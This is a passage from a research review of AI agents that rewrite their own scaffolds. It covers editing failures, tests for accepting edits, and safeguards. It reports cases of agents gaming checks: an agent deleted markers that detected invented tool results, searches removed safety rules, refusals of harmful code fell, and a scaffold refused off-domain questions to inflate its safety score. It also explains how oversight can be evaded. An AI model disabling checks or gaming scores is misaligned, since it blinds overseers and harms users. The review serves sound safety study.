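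These trials also cast some doubt on whether repeated self-modification is needed. On the command-line benchmark, one rewrite based on 120 runs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's held-out score from 73.6% to 88.5%, while ten rewrites based on 12 runs each raised it to 81.6%. The difference could be chance, but the single rewrite, which isn't recursive, did at least as well. On the simulated phone, a single rewrite brought no gain because the records of 120 runs were too long for the model to read. Xu also didn't test a version in which the edited scaffold solves the tasks but the original one makes all the edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine included such a comparison, and without one here we can't tell whether the agent became a better editor.

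According to Xu, *HarnessDev* (2026) also has models build up a minimal scaffold, and they can edit all of its code. The model itself chooses which version to keep, and the tasks all come from one kind of work.

### How the editing goes wrong

GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two OpenAI models, produced a scaffold that scored nine points lower than the 49-line one it started with. In the first iteration, it added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets long. This code could delete the user's request, and the agent would then repeat the same investigations until time ran out. Luna identified the repetition in the records and attributed it to useless attempts by the model. Over the next three iterations, it cut the history the agent keeps from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which made the problem worse. In 89 of 100 held-out runs on the simulated phone, the agent deleted the user's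 request after receiving it.

Reading 60 run records to find their common fault is evidently harder than doing most of the tasks. Specialised training might help weaker models do this. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, and reports accuracy comparable to Meta-Harness's on text classification.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake in its last iteration. In one of the runs it read, the agent had asked the user a question, received no reply, and then placed an order it couldn't cancel. According to the messaging tool's description, a call ends the agent's turn, so Sol made the scaffold end the task after any such call. On the simulated phone, this made it impossible to finish tasks in which the situation changes after the first message. The agent had solved 8 of 20 such held-out tasks before the change,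 and it solved none afterward. The batch Sol read included a few old tasks to prevent this kind of loss, but none of this type.

Other side effects don't appear in the scores. Two of Sol's three runs cost over $600 each, while the third cost about $200. The two expensive scaffolds altered earlier parts of the conversation before every model call, so the provider could not reuse its previous computation on those parts. The prompt that asked for the edits did not mention cost.

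### What a change has to pass

Comparing scores before adopting a new version might have stopped Luna's decline, but the comparison wouldn't be reliable with so few tasks. Scores on two batches of 60 different tasks can easily differ by nine points by chance. The 2026 systems handle this problem in different ways.

| System | What the agent may change | What it reads first | What a change must pass |
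|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | the whole scaffold of another model | all earlier code, scores and run records | it must run; the final choice is by score |
| Self-Harness | selected parts of its own scaffold | failures grouped by cause, and summaries of past edits | no lower score on two sets of tasks, and a higher score on at least one |
| Xu's system | all its own code above the fixed interface | the latest batch of run records, and its notes | it must run and keep to the line budget |

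Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system, works on a shorter timescale. As Xu describes it, the agent starts with only a command shell and writes new tools while it solves a task, so a tool can be useful even if it helps only with that task.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest test for edits of the three in the table. It runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks and groups the failures by what the grader rejected and what the agent did to cause it. Two runs that timed out belong to different groups if one was stuck in a loop and the other was waiting for a download. The model that runs in the scaffold then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system scores every edit on those tasks and on a second set whose run records the model never receives, and merges the edits that pass.

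The team tried this with three models on three benchmarks, and scores on both sets rose in all nine combinations. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the score rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the first set and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the second. The edits were sensible and differed between models. MiniMax's scaffold now prompts the agent to create required files earlier, while GLM-5's preserves environment settings from one shell command to the next.

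Scores on the second set, which Zhang and colleagues call held-out, help decide which edits survive. The rule rejects edits that lower the score on either set, so both scores are almost certain to rise somewhat. An edit with no effect would pass by luck at least a quarter of the time. The Terminal-Bench scores on the second set also appear to come from only 42 runs, so chance may explain why MiniMax gained three times as much there as on the tasks it could study. The larger gains are probably partly real, but measuring them would require a third set of tasks.

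In a survey of this research, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, make the same objection to reusing the second set, and derive what a rigorous test would require. Suppose each of T rounds compares up to K edits with the current scaffold on m new tasks. To keep the overall chance of accepting a harmful edit below δ, a round should accept an edit only if its measured gain exceeds

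√(2 · ln(KT/δ) / m)

With four edits in each of five rounds and δ = 0.05, the threshold for 100 tasks is 35 percentage points. Accepting a 5-point gain would require about 4,800 tasks per round that the search had never used. This bound is cautious because it allows for the largest possible variation in scores, and a test based on the observed variation would need fewer tasks. Still, these systems use only a few dozen tasks, so some of the changes they accept are surely useless or harmful.

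### Better scaffolds or more attempts

A search over scaffolds attempts each task many times, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether those attempts would be better spent on the tasks themselves. They gave four methods the same budget of five attempts per task on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the original scaffold.
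- Sequential refinement also keeps the scaffold, but each attempt starts from a summary of the last one.
- Scaffold evolution runs all the tasks, has the model revise the shared scaffold, and repeats. It uses an existing system called Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that looks for ready-made scaffolds elsewhere.
- Per-task editing revises the scaffold separately for each task.

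The table averages results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, each method submits one answer without access to the benchmark's tests. In the second, each method makes five attempts and receives test results after each one, and a task counts as solved if any attempt passes.

| Method | Without tests, one answer | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
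| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Per-task editing | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, scaffold evolution did no better than a single attempt with the original scaffold, which scored about 68%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, scaffold evolution still came last.

Wang and colleagues also compare single answers in the setting with tests, where parallel sampling scores 82.0% and the evolved scaffold scores 69.7%. This comparison is unfair to scaffold evolution because parallel sampling uses the tests to pick the right answer out of five, while the evolved scaffold gets one attempt.

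The second column of the table also helps show whether a new scaffold lets a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before or only makes it succeed more consistently. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests this by running the original and optimised scaffolds repeatedly and comparing how many tasks each solves at least once. By that standard, the table shows no sign of new ability, since five attempts with the original scaffold solved more tasks than five attempts during scaffold evolution.

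These figures leave out the cost of repeated attempts, which recurs on every new task. A better scaffold costs little extra once it exists, provided it works on tasks outside the search. To check this, the team evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using another 10, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the scaffolds were evolved.

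That result is hard to reconcile with Xu's, where GPT-5.6 Sol gained 18 points and GLM-5.3 gained 12.6 on 29 held-out tasks from the same benchmark. Chance could explain a little of the difference, because a test in which three models attempt 34 tasks twice could miss a true gain of a few points. The models and the editing methods also differ. Another likely reason is that Xu's 49-line starting scaffold crashes when a command prints too much and waits indefinitely when one hangs, so any competent editor could easily improve it. Wang's scaffold also starts with only a shell tool, but if it already handled such problems, its editor had much less to fix. The small gain over Terminus-KIRA in Meta-Harness also fits this explanation.

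Wang and colleagues did find large gains in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no instructions, in which an agent must work out the rules and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with a person. With a fixed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 on the 25 public games. When it could revise its memory during play, it scored 59.3, and when it could also write new skills and tools, it scored 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. One tool the agents wrote compares two frames of a game to show what changed. On five longer games and simulations, where the starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, the gains were 6.4 and 3.9 points.

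These edits apply to the current game, just as Live-SWE-agent's tools apply to a single task. They are good evidence that an agent can build tools for an unfamiliar problem, but the experiment did not test whether those tools help with the next problem.

### One model under many scaffolds

How much a redesign can contribute depends on how much scores vary between scaffolds running the same model. Lee and colleagues collected relevant leaderboard results. On Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminus 2, a simple reference scaffold, and 75.3% in the best human-built scaffold apart from ForgeCode. ForgeCode was listed at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the public code. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 13.9% in OpenHands to 35.5% in Goose.

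A spread of around 20 points is large, but it overstates what a user would notice on other work because several teams tuned their scaffolds to this benchmark. More code doesn't reliably help, since the roughly 100-line mini-swe-agent scored 29.8% with Haiku, ahead of both OpenHands and Claude Code. The model matters more than the scaffold. Replacing Haiku with Opus added 30 to 41 points in the three scaffolds with results for both.

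Scaffolds also differ in which tasks they solve. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, ran the open model Qwen-3.8-27B in three scaffolds on 1,247 command-line tasks, with the same number of attempts in each. The model solved 285 tasks in the best scaffold and 352 across all three. It would have solved some of the additional 67 if given three times as many attempts in the best scaffold, so 67 is an upper limit on the gain from using different scaffolds.

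### Whether stronger models will need scaffolds

Many researchers expect elaborate scaffolds to become unnecessary. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most command-line tasks that current models can solve. Xu argues that human-designed steps in the search itself mainly make up for weaknesses of today's models.

Xu's results strongly support this view. On four of the five benchmarks outside the search, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.2 points higher on average in Codex than in the 49-line loop. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also support it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18 points on the games when it could write tools as well as memory, but the team that built the memory-only scaffold reports perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, so adding tools could not raise its score.

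Training can also move some of a scaffold's work into the model. Li and colleagues took the successful runs from their three scaffolds and had Qwen turn each into a plan that left out the answer and any features of the original scaffold. Qwen then solved the tasks again in the plain Terminus 2 scaffold with the plan as private guidance, and the researchers trained it on the new runs with the plan removed. The trained model solved 74.2% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks within three attempts in the plain scaffold, up from 57.0%. Training on the original runs gave about 53%, so the rewriting was important, but the rewritten set was also over five times as large. Practice on thousands of command-line runs would probably help a model even if it absorbed nothing from the scaffolds.

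The opposing view is that some functions have to stay outside the model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper predicted for external memory, parallel workflows and advanced tools. The clearest examples in Xu's logs are simpler functions, such as retrying a stalled call. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash's first model call got no reply before the task's 15-minute limit. The evolved scaffold cancelled the same call after 7 minutes and sent it again, and the model went on to solve the task. Even a more capable model couldn't interrupt its own stalled call, because it can't act until the call returns. Permissions and logs also have to be outside the model if they are to constrain it.

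The scaffold's role in other functions is less clear. A strong model can learn to set time limits on its own commands or to print only the first lines of a file, and the scaffold then matters only when the model fails to do so. Training can also teach a model to check its work, but running a test still requires a tool, and a review in a fresh conversation requires code to start one. Memory that lasts between sessions has to be stored somewhere, but a folder of files that the model manages itself may be enough.

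A better scaffold can still help a strong model as much as a weak one. Wei and colleagues report scores on spreadsheet tasks for four OpenAI models, before and after a search that improved how the scaffold previews files, checks output and recovers from failed tool calls. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, rose from 29.9% to 77.6%, and the strongest, GPT-5.5, rose from 37.4% to 85.8%, a gain of about 48 points each. The low starting scores suggest that the original scaffold did not show information that every model needed.

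Other studies that Xu reviews found that the strongest models benefit less than weaker ones from a given improvement. In Xu's own experiment, the stronger model of each family gained more, but each model had to write the improvement as well as use it. Running Luna in the scaffold that Sol wrote would help separate these two skills.

The scaffolds the models wrote for themselves were fairly simple. Xu's prompt listed skills, memory and subagents as possible additions, but none of the four models built any of them. The tasks were unrelated and each appeared only once in the main search, so a memory of earlier tasks would have helped little. Most of what the models added keeps a run from crashing, stalling or stopping before it has delivered anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 430 lines of this kind of code were enough to match Codex.

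## When generated agents satisfy the score and not the task

A search over agents keeps changes that raise the score, whether or not they improve the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues use the term "objective hacking" for changes that raise the score without achieving what the score's designers wanted to measure. A small experiment in their Darwin Gödel Machine paper, separate from the main runs, produced a clear case.

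### The agent that removed the markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the paper's SWE-bench agents, sometimes made up tool results in very long conversations. Instead of calling a tool, it wrote out the call and an invented result as ordinary text. In the paper's example, it wrote that six tests of Django's database shell had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they ran so fast, although no test had run. Invented results stay in the conversation, and Sakana AI describes the agent later using them as evidence that its changes worked.

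Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine to remove this fault. Each new agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because a fault that appears in one task is likely to appear in others. On each task, the agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and then a second if the model had used tools in every call. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

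To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A model that imitates the log copies the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text shows that it invented a call. The agents had instructions not to change the markers, and the researchers hid the code that checked for markers.

The search ran for 150 iterations. One agent, which the paper calls node 96, scored 1.67, which is consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls so that the agent could recognise invented tool output, then tried several remedies, such as deleting that output from the text when no tool had run. This is close to hiding a symptom, but it should at least stop the model from relying on the false result later.

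Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In simplified form, its last edit replaced the first of these lines with the second:

```
log.append({MARKER: tool_name, RESULT_MARKER: result})
log.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name, "result": result}})
```

The log still recorded every real tool call, but without the markers. Claude could keep inventing results, and the check could no longer detect them.

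It is hard to tell whether the model meant to defeat the check. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format". The edit could have been an honest attempt to tidy the log, although it broke an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could read the checking code, though they give no counts. This suggests that some hacks relied on knowledge of the check and weren't accidents. Hiding the code helped, but it couldn't prevent node 114's edit because the markers had to be in code that the agent could change.

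### Why selection keeps such changes

The outer loop uses only the score, so it would have treated node 114 the same way whatever the model intended. A search that favours high scores can select an agent that disables a check even if the model isn't trying to cheat, provided the search makes enough attempts. If one edit in 50 happens to disable a check, a search that tries 150 edits will include at least one of these about 95% of the time, and the resulting agent will go to the top of the ranking.

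Held-out tests, which correct for lucky scores, don't solve this problem. Node 114 would probably score 2.0 on new tasks as well, because its edit disables the check on every task.

Descendants can inherit a hack because each child starts as a copy of its parent's code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hacked solution can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. In its system, a separate agent inspects each candidate's code, and suspected hacks can't become parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine never picks an agent with a perfect score as a parent, so if it treated 2.0 as perfect, node 114 had no descendants. A hack that scored 1.9 would have been among the most likely parents. Wang, Zhang and Shao audited published runs from five systems in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026),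 and report that similar changes recur and often persist in the best agent's lineage.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) tests what selection can do when no model proposes the changes. The agent in the experiment has notes with login details for several apps, and in some tasks the notes include another user's login. Four written rules prohibit the agent, in different ways, from using other people's accounts. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of these rules were each enough alone to prevent this. In each of eight rounds, a program proposed deleting one of the remaining rules at random, and the loop accepted the deletion if the agent solved more of a batch of 40 tasks without that rule.

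Five of six such searches ended with an agent that misused logins in more than 5% of risky tasks, and four of those five agents had no rules left. As long as one sufficient rule remains, deleting another hardly changes the agent's behaviour, so whether the search keeps the deletion depends mostly on chance differences in the task score.

When the loop required a statistically significant gain, it accepted 4% of proposed deletions instead of 48%, and none of the six searches lost protection. But following the rules in that environment barely hindered the agent. In a second environment, the agent had to clear old entries from a simulated service in three steps, and following the safety rules used up steps. DeepSeek solved 30% of the ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. Deleting rules therefore produced real gains in task performance, and 7 of 12 searches lost protection despite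 the significance test.

Testing on more tasks made this problem worse. When one rule lowered the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points, all six searches with 20-task batches kept their protection, while all six with 40-task batches lost it. With a larger batch, a search can detect smaller gains, including those from deleting a safeguard. Larger batches are the usual remedy for lucky scores, but they can also make a search better at removing anything useful that the score doesn't measure.

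### Losing refusals while learning to code

A search can also make an agent less safe without changing any written rule. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended harm "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on the HumanEval programming exercises with the open model Qwen2.5-72B, then sent requests for harmful code to both the starting workflow and the best one found. The best workflow refused 5.6% of the requests, down from 36.3% for the starting workflow, and produced harmful code for 83.1%, up from 54.4%.

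The new workflow, which looked harmless, generates three solutions independently and has the model choose one. Shao and colleagues found that the model favored more detailed solutions when choosing, so it could select a working malicious program over a harmless imitation. The number of attempts may explain most of the fall in refusals. If the model refuses in 36.3% of attempts, independently each time, it refuses in all three only about 5% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. This is only a rough explanation, because the same model's attempts at the same request are surely not independent.

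The same workflow written by hand would presumably have given the same result. Automated design adds the risk that a search selects the workflow for its programming score before anyone has measured refusals. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent also makes up to three attempts and chooses among them, so it is worth testing the same way.

Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with memory. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and summarised the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling the model to treat the memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

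In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent saved its past conversations and the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it had started offering refunds too freely. To study this more widely, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which the agent's memory favoured a tempting but wrong action. The models took an unsafe action in 71.8% of these cases on average, and in none without the memory. Because the cases were designed to mislead, this figure measures how easily a bad memory can misdirect a model, not how often agents form such memories.

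Agents also wrote unsafe tools for themselves. In 25 pairs of tasks, they could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, a tool that unpacks archives might later receive an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, rated 65.5% of the outcomes unsafe on average across eight models. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but its results show 76% only for the worst model.

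### Putting safety into the score

If searches neglect whatever the score leaves out, one remedy is to include safety in the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Rosser and Foerster (2025) tried it in *AgentBreeder*, using scaffolds like those of Meta Agent Search and starting from the same seven hand-designed agents. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds, each by changing one earlier scaffold or combining two.

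AgentBreeder scores each scaffold on capability and safety. It groups similar scaffolds and, within each group, picks parents that no other scaffold beats on one score without doing worse on the other. The safety test uses prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and a language model judges the responses.

Rosser and Foerster report that three searches improved safety by an average of 79.4% while maintaining or improving capability. The table shows the scaffolds that average is based on and one they excluded. The best starting agents scored 40.8% on safety and 87.2% on helpfulness, which was tested separately with ordinary questions.

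| Scaffold | Capability | Best starting agent's capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 62.0 | 78.0 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Multi-task | 84.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Science | 36.8% | 32.4% | 49.2% | 86.8% |
| Science, excluded | 31.2% | 32.4% | 95.2% | 49.6% |

The average combines relative gains of about 111%, 107% and 21%. The two larger gains came with losses on other measures. The reading scaffold was worse at reading than six of the seven starting agents, so it did not maintain its capability, and the multi-task scaffold lost about 11 points in helpfulness. The science scaffold kept its other scores, but its safety gain of 8.4 points is close to the margin of error.

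The excluded scaffold got its 95.2% by refusing to answer questions outside its domain. This is another case of objective hacking, with safety as the objective. Rosser and Foerster detected it because they had also measured helpfulness, and they themselves removed such scaffolds from the results. Including safety in the score clearly changes what the search finds, but the safety score needs as much protection from hacking as any other.

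They also ran a search that rewarded harmful answers along with reading ability, and concluded that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. Their results hardly support this. The share of unsafe answers rose from 76.8% for the worst starting agent to 81.6%, an increase within the margins of error. The reading search that rewarded safety more than doubled the best starting score.

When Rosser and Foerster rewarded capability alone, safety rose slightly. Safety fell with AFlow, but the models and safety tests were different, and AFlow's drop came from one particular design. Searching for capability doesn't always make agents less safe, and the outcome probably depends on which designs score well.

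Designers could instead make safety a condition that every accepted change must meet. *Harmony Harness* (2026), by contrast, keeps security as a separate objective, partly to explore how it trades off against function. A condition prevents safety from being traded for capability, but only if a test can detect the harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a new harm that occurs in 0.8% of risky tasks, So and colleagues calculate that a loop needs about 200 paired runs for each proposed change.

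Even a good test can miss the loss of a safeguard. In one search, the loop rejected any deletion that caused new harm in the risky tasks it tested, but it accepted three others. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. No single rule was enough to restrain Qwen, so it probably depended on several rules overlapping, and the search had removed that overlap.

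People often discover what a score omits only after a search has exploited the gap. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. A second model checked each experiment's scoring for common loopholes before the search began. Programs that exploited the scoring still appeared often, so users had to watch early runs, correct the objective and start again.

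### Whether people can read the changes

The strongest reason for optimism about these systems is that scaffolds are text, so a person can compare a child agent's code with its parent's line by line. Nobody can usefully do that with the weights of two neural networks. The Darwin Gödel Machine records every change, and Sakana AI says this record let the team catch node 114's hack quickly. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns and colleagues also treat human oversight of the agent's code and reasoning as a key safeguard, but consider it clearly inadequate on its own if a system also updates its weights.

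The early experiments produced agents slowly enough for people to review them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. Xu's final scaffold, at 524 lines, would take an afternoon to read. But the best group-evolved agent had 9,663 added lines, which would take about 32 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. A company running many searches at once could not have people read every candidate.

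If candidate agents run only in isolation, people may not need to read each one during the search. They can wait until the end and read only the lineage of the agent they want to use. This greatly reduces the work, but a hack early in the lineage may already have misdirected the rest of the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the outer loop evaluates each change without human intervention, so reviewers find problems afterwards rather than prevent them.

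Reading an agent's code and testing it catch different problems, so neither can replace the other. Code that is easy to read can still be hard to understand. Node 114's edit is short and clear, but it looks like routine maintenance to anyone who doesn't know that the check relies on the markers. The AFlow workflow was also easy to read, but its effect on refusals became apparent only when Shao and colleagues tested it. In So and colleagues' experiment, tests could hardly detect the deletions, but a reader would notice immediately that a safety rule was gone.

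Zhang and colleagues also report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, and say that the changes mainly concerned coding. The edits in the final agents support this, which is reassuring about those runs. But the agents worked in isolation on ordinary programming tasks, where they had little opportunity to do harm. Bad outcomes can also occur without malice, as with the AFlow workflow, which contains no malicious code, and node 114, which defeated its check with what may have been a careless edit. Zhang and colleagues say that scaled-up versions of their system could be unsafe.

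### What the safeguards can prevent

The main experiments with self-modifying agents used similar safeguards. The table sets out what each can do.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution, with limited network access | damage to the host computer; most attempts to fetch answers from the internet | a misleading score obtained inside the isolated environment |
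| Time limits | endless loops and runaway use of resources | a bad change that runs quickly |
| Logs and a recorded lineage | further use of a bad change, once someone has found it | a hack that nobody looks for; false entries, if the agent writes the log |
| Fixed outer loop | edits to the scoring code, the archive and the selection rule | edits to the evidence that the scoring code reads |

Node 114 got past the last of these safeguards. It could not access the scoring code, but that code relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. Hyperagents keeps its evaluation fixed, but it could have the same weakness if a score depended on records that an agent can edit.

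Xu puts all the safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify. They include a scan of each run for hacking and a fixed interface that records every model call and shell command. A check based on that record could compare the tool results a model reports with the commands that ran, regardless of what the scaffold wrote in its own log, so Node 114's edit would not defeat it. Xu still recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

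Hacks that depend on particular tasks, such as the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote into its scaffold in Xu's trial runs, need a different defence, testing on held-out tasks. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve scaffolds, shows the editing model the expected answers so that it can diagnose failures, but the agent being scored gets a fresh workspace and a copy of each task without the answers. Held-out testing starts only after the chosen scaffold is final, and the editing model never receives the results.

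Freezing the safety instructions would protect against the deletions that So and colleagues studied, and they found that it preserved the overlapping rules. It would not have helped with AFlow, where the refusals came from the base model and the search had no safety instructions to delete. Someone has to send the finished agent harmful requests before release to detect the lost refusals. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy their agents in real development work, which protected users from any faults that the other safeguards missed.

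## What the experiments show about models producing agents

An old proposal in AI safety is to build systems that only answer questions, and to leave all action to people. One worry about this proposal is that an answer can be a program. An AI that doesn't itself pursue goals over long periods could, when someone asks it for a solution, output a program that does. This claim combines five others:

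- A model can write a working agent.
- It can do so without running as an agent itself.
- It would do so even if nobody asked for an agent, because an agent solves the problem best.
- The product can be a stronger agent than its maker.
- The product's goal can differ from what people wanted.

There is very strong evidence that models can write working agents, but almost none that they do so unasked. The table compares the main systems.

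| System | Did people ask for an agent? | Designer | What set the goal | Who ran the product | Where its ability came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | yes | GPT-4, in a loop of 25 or 30 designs | score on validation questions | the search code | mainly GPT-3.5, called many times |
| AFlow | yes, a workflow | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a loop of up to 20 rounds | score on validation questions | the search code | mainly GPT-4o mini, with code execution and tests |
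| MAS-GPT | yes, through its training examples | a trained 32B model, in one call | the user's question | the researchers' code | the executor, from Llama-3-70B to o1-preview |
| Weak-for-Strong | yes, a workflow | a 7B model, in a loop of ten rounds | score on validation questions | the search code | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | yes, a better coding agent | the agent itself, with proposals from o1, in a loop of 80 | score on coding tasks | the search code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini, with better tools and retries |
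| Hyperagents | only to modify an existing agent's code | the agent itself, in a loop of up to 200 | scores in each domain | the search code | the base model; for robots, also a learning algorithm and a simulator |
| Meta-Harness | yes, a scaffold | Claude Code, in a loop | score on the search tasks | the search code | the frozen model |
| Xu's system | yes, a better scaffold | the agent itself, in a loop of five or seven | a request to do better on unseen tasks, and graders' output | the search code | the frozen model, with fewer crashes and stalls |

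### What a single call has produced

Language models can write working agents. GPT-5.6 Sol turned a 49-line loop into a scaffold that matched OpenAI's Codex. Hu et al. and Xu supplied some basic parts, such as a function that queries the model, but this helped little because such a function takes only a few lines.

It is less clear that a model can do this without running as an agent. MAS-GPT's designer comes closest, since it writes a whole program in one call and retains nothing afterwards. But Ye and colleagues first had to train it on 11,442 examples, and each of its programs answers one question and then stops. The coding agents in the table can work on a task for many steps, but their designers were themselves coding agents. So none of these designers does exactly what the claim describes, which is to return a long-running agent from a single call.

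That gap probably reflects what researchers chose to test. On most of the benchmarks outside Xu's search, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well in the 49-line starting loop as in Codex. A model that wrote those 49 lines in a single reply would have produced a capable agent, and recent models could surely do that.

What counts as the designer is also debatable. In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 only replies to prompts, but together with the search loop it arguably forms an agent. Restricting a model to single replies therefore achieves little if other software feeds those replies back to it.

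A system can plan its own conversion into an agent without already being one, because writing down a procedure doesn't require carrying it out. MAS-GPT's designer, for example, writes a program that tries two methods twice and compares the results, but it doesn't carry out those steps itself.

### Whether a model would do it unasked

*Tools want to become agents* argues that even a tool, meaning an AI that only gives advice, would tend to recommend an agent. If someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, which is smart and might be able to improve itself. Leaving it idle would waste the most useful resource, so the best plan has the AI carry out the work.

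This argument can apply to a tool that doesn't want anything, but only if the tool searches seriously for the best plan, rather than giving the sort of answer people usually give, and only if that plan involves an agent. For short questions, the best plan often doesn't involve one. With GPT-5, a simple vote among several answers did at least as well as a designed agent on such questions. An agent is more clearly the best solution when the task requires reading files, acting on them and responding to the results.

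We can't tell from the experiments whether a model would choose to build an agent on its own, because people asked for an agent or a change to one in every case. MAS-GPT's designer answered even the simple dipole question with an agent system, but it had learned from examples that all did the same, so its behaviour shows only that training can instil the habit.

Xu's experiment provides a little evidence in the other direction. None of the four models added subagents (agents that another agent can start and give work to), although the prompt suggested them. But subagents may not have helped with the tasks.

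Researchers could test directly, with few resources, whether a model produces an agent without being asked for one. They could give the model a job too long for one reply, such as watching a server for a month and fixing whatever breaks, and let it return any kind of file, without mentioning agents. They would then count how often the file contained a loop that calls a model rather than an ordinary script or a list of instructions. They would also have to vary whether the prompt mentions access to a model, because describing how to call one is already a hint.

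### Whether the product is stronger than its maker

Whether a product counts as stronger than its maker depends heavily on which model it calls. Let s(M, Σ) be the score of base model M in scaffold Σ. If the maker is model M₁ in a simple scaffold Σ₀, and the product is model M₂ in a new scaffold Σ₁, the difference between their scores is

s(M₂, Σ₁) − s(M₁, Σ₀) = [s(M₂, Σ₀) − s(M₁, Σ₀)] + [s(M₂, Σ₁) − s(M₂, Σ₀)]

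The first bracket is the gain from using a different model, and the second is the gain from the new scaffold. MAS-GPT's programs made o1-preview better at competition mathematics, and that gain belongs in the second bracket. The finished system was also far better at mathematics than the 32-billion-parameter designer, but most of that difference belongs in the first bracket, which the designer did not affect.

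The comparison is clearest when the maker and the agent it produces use the same model, because none of the gain can then come from a difference between models. On the ARC puzzles, GPT-4 produced agents that scored about twice as high as it did. The starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-editor variant did the same, with help from o1's proposals. But these gains include the benefit of extra computation, since the new agents could make many more model calls per task.

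None of this changes the weights of M₂. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model as slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. A maker that trained a better base model would raise the first bracket, which is closer to what people usually mean by an AI building its successor. Of these experiments, the robot experiment in Hyperagents comes closest, because its final step trained a new network with a skill that the language models didn't have. But people supplied the learning algorithm, and the skill was narrow.

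In theory, a machine can build something more complex than itself. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, from the late 1940s. The theory separates the mechanism that builds from the description it reads, so editing the description can lead to successors of increasing complexity. This establishes that such a process is possible, but not that a language model can do it.

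### Goals that people didn't want

Several of the agent systems that models produced did not do what people wanted. Node 114 disabled a check, an AFlow workflow lost most of its refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold ended some tasks too early.

The experiments are good evidence that an agent can depart from its makers' intentions, but in all three cases the cause was an incomplete score or a careless edit. The researchers found no agent that pursued its own aim from one task to the next, though the experiments gave agents little opportunity to do so. They are therefore not evidence either way about whether agents develop such aims. More tests can expose an incomplete score, but they might miss a long-term aim, because an agent that has one could behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

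### A cheap programming task, or a wrapper

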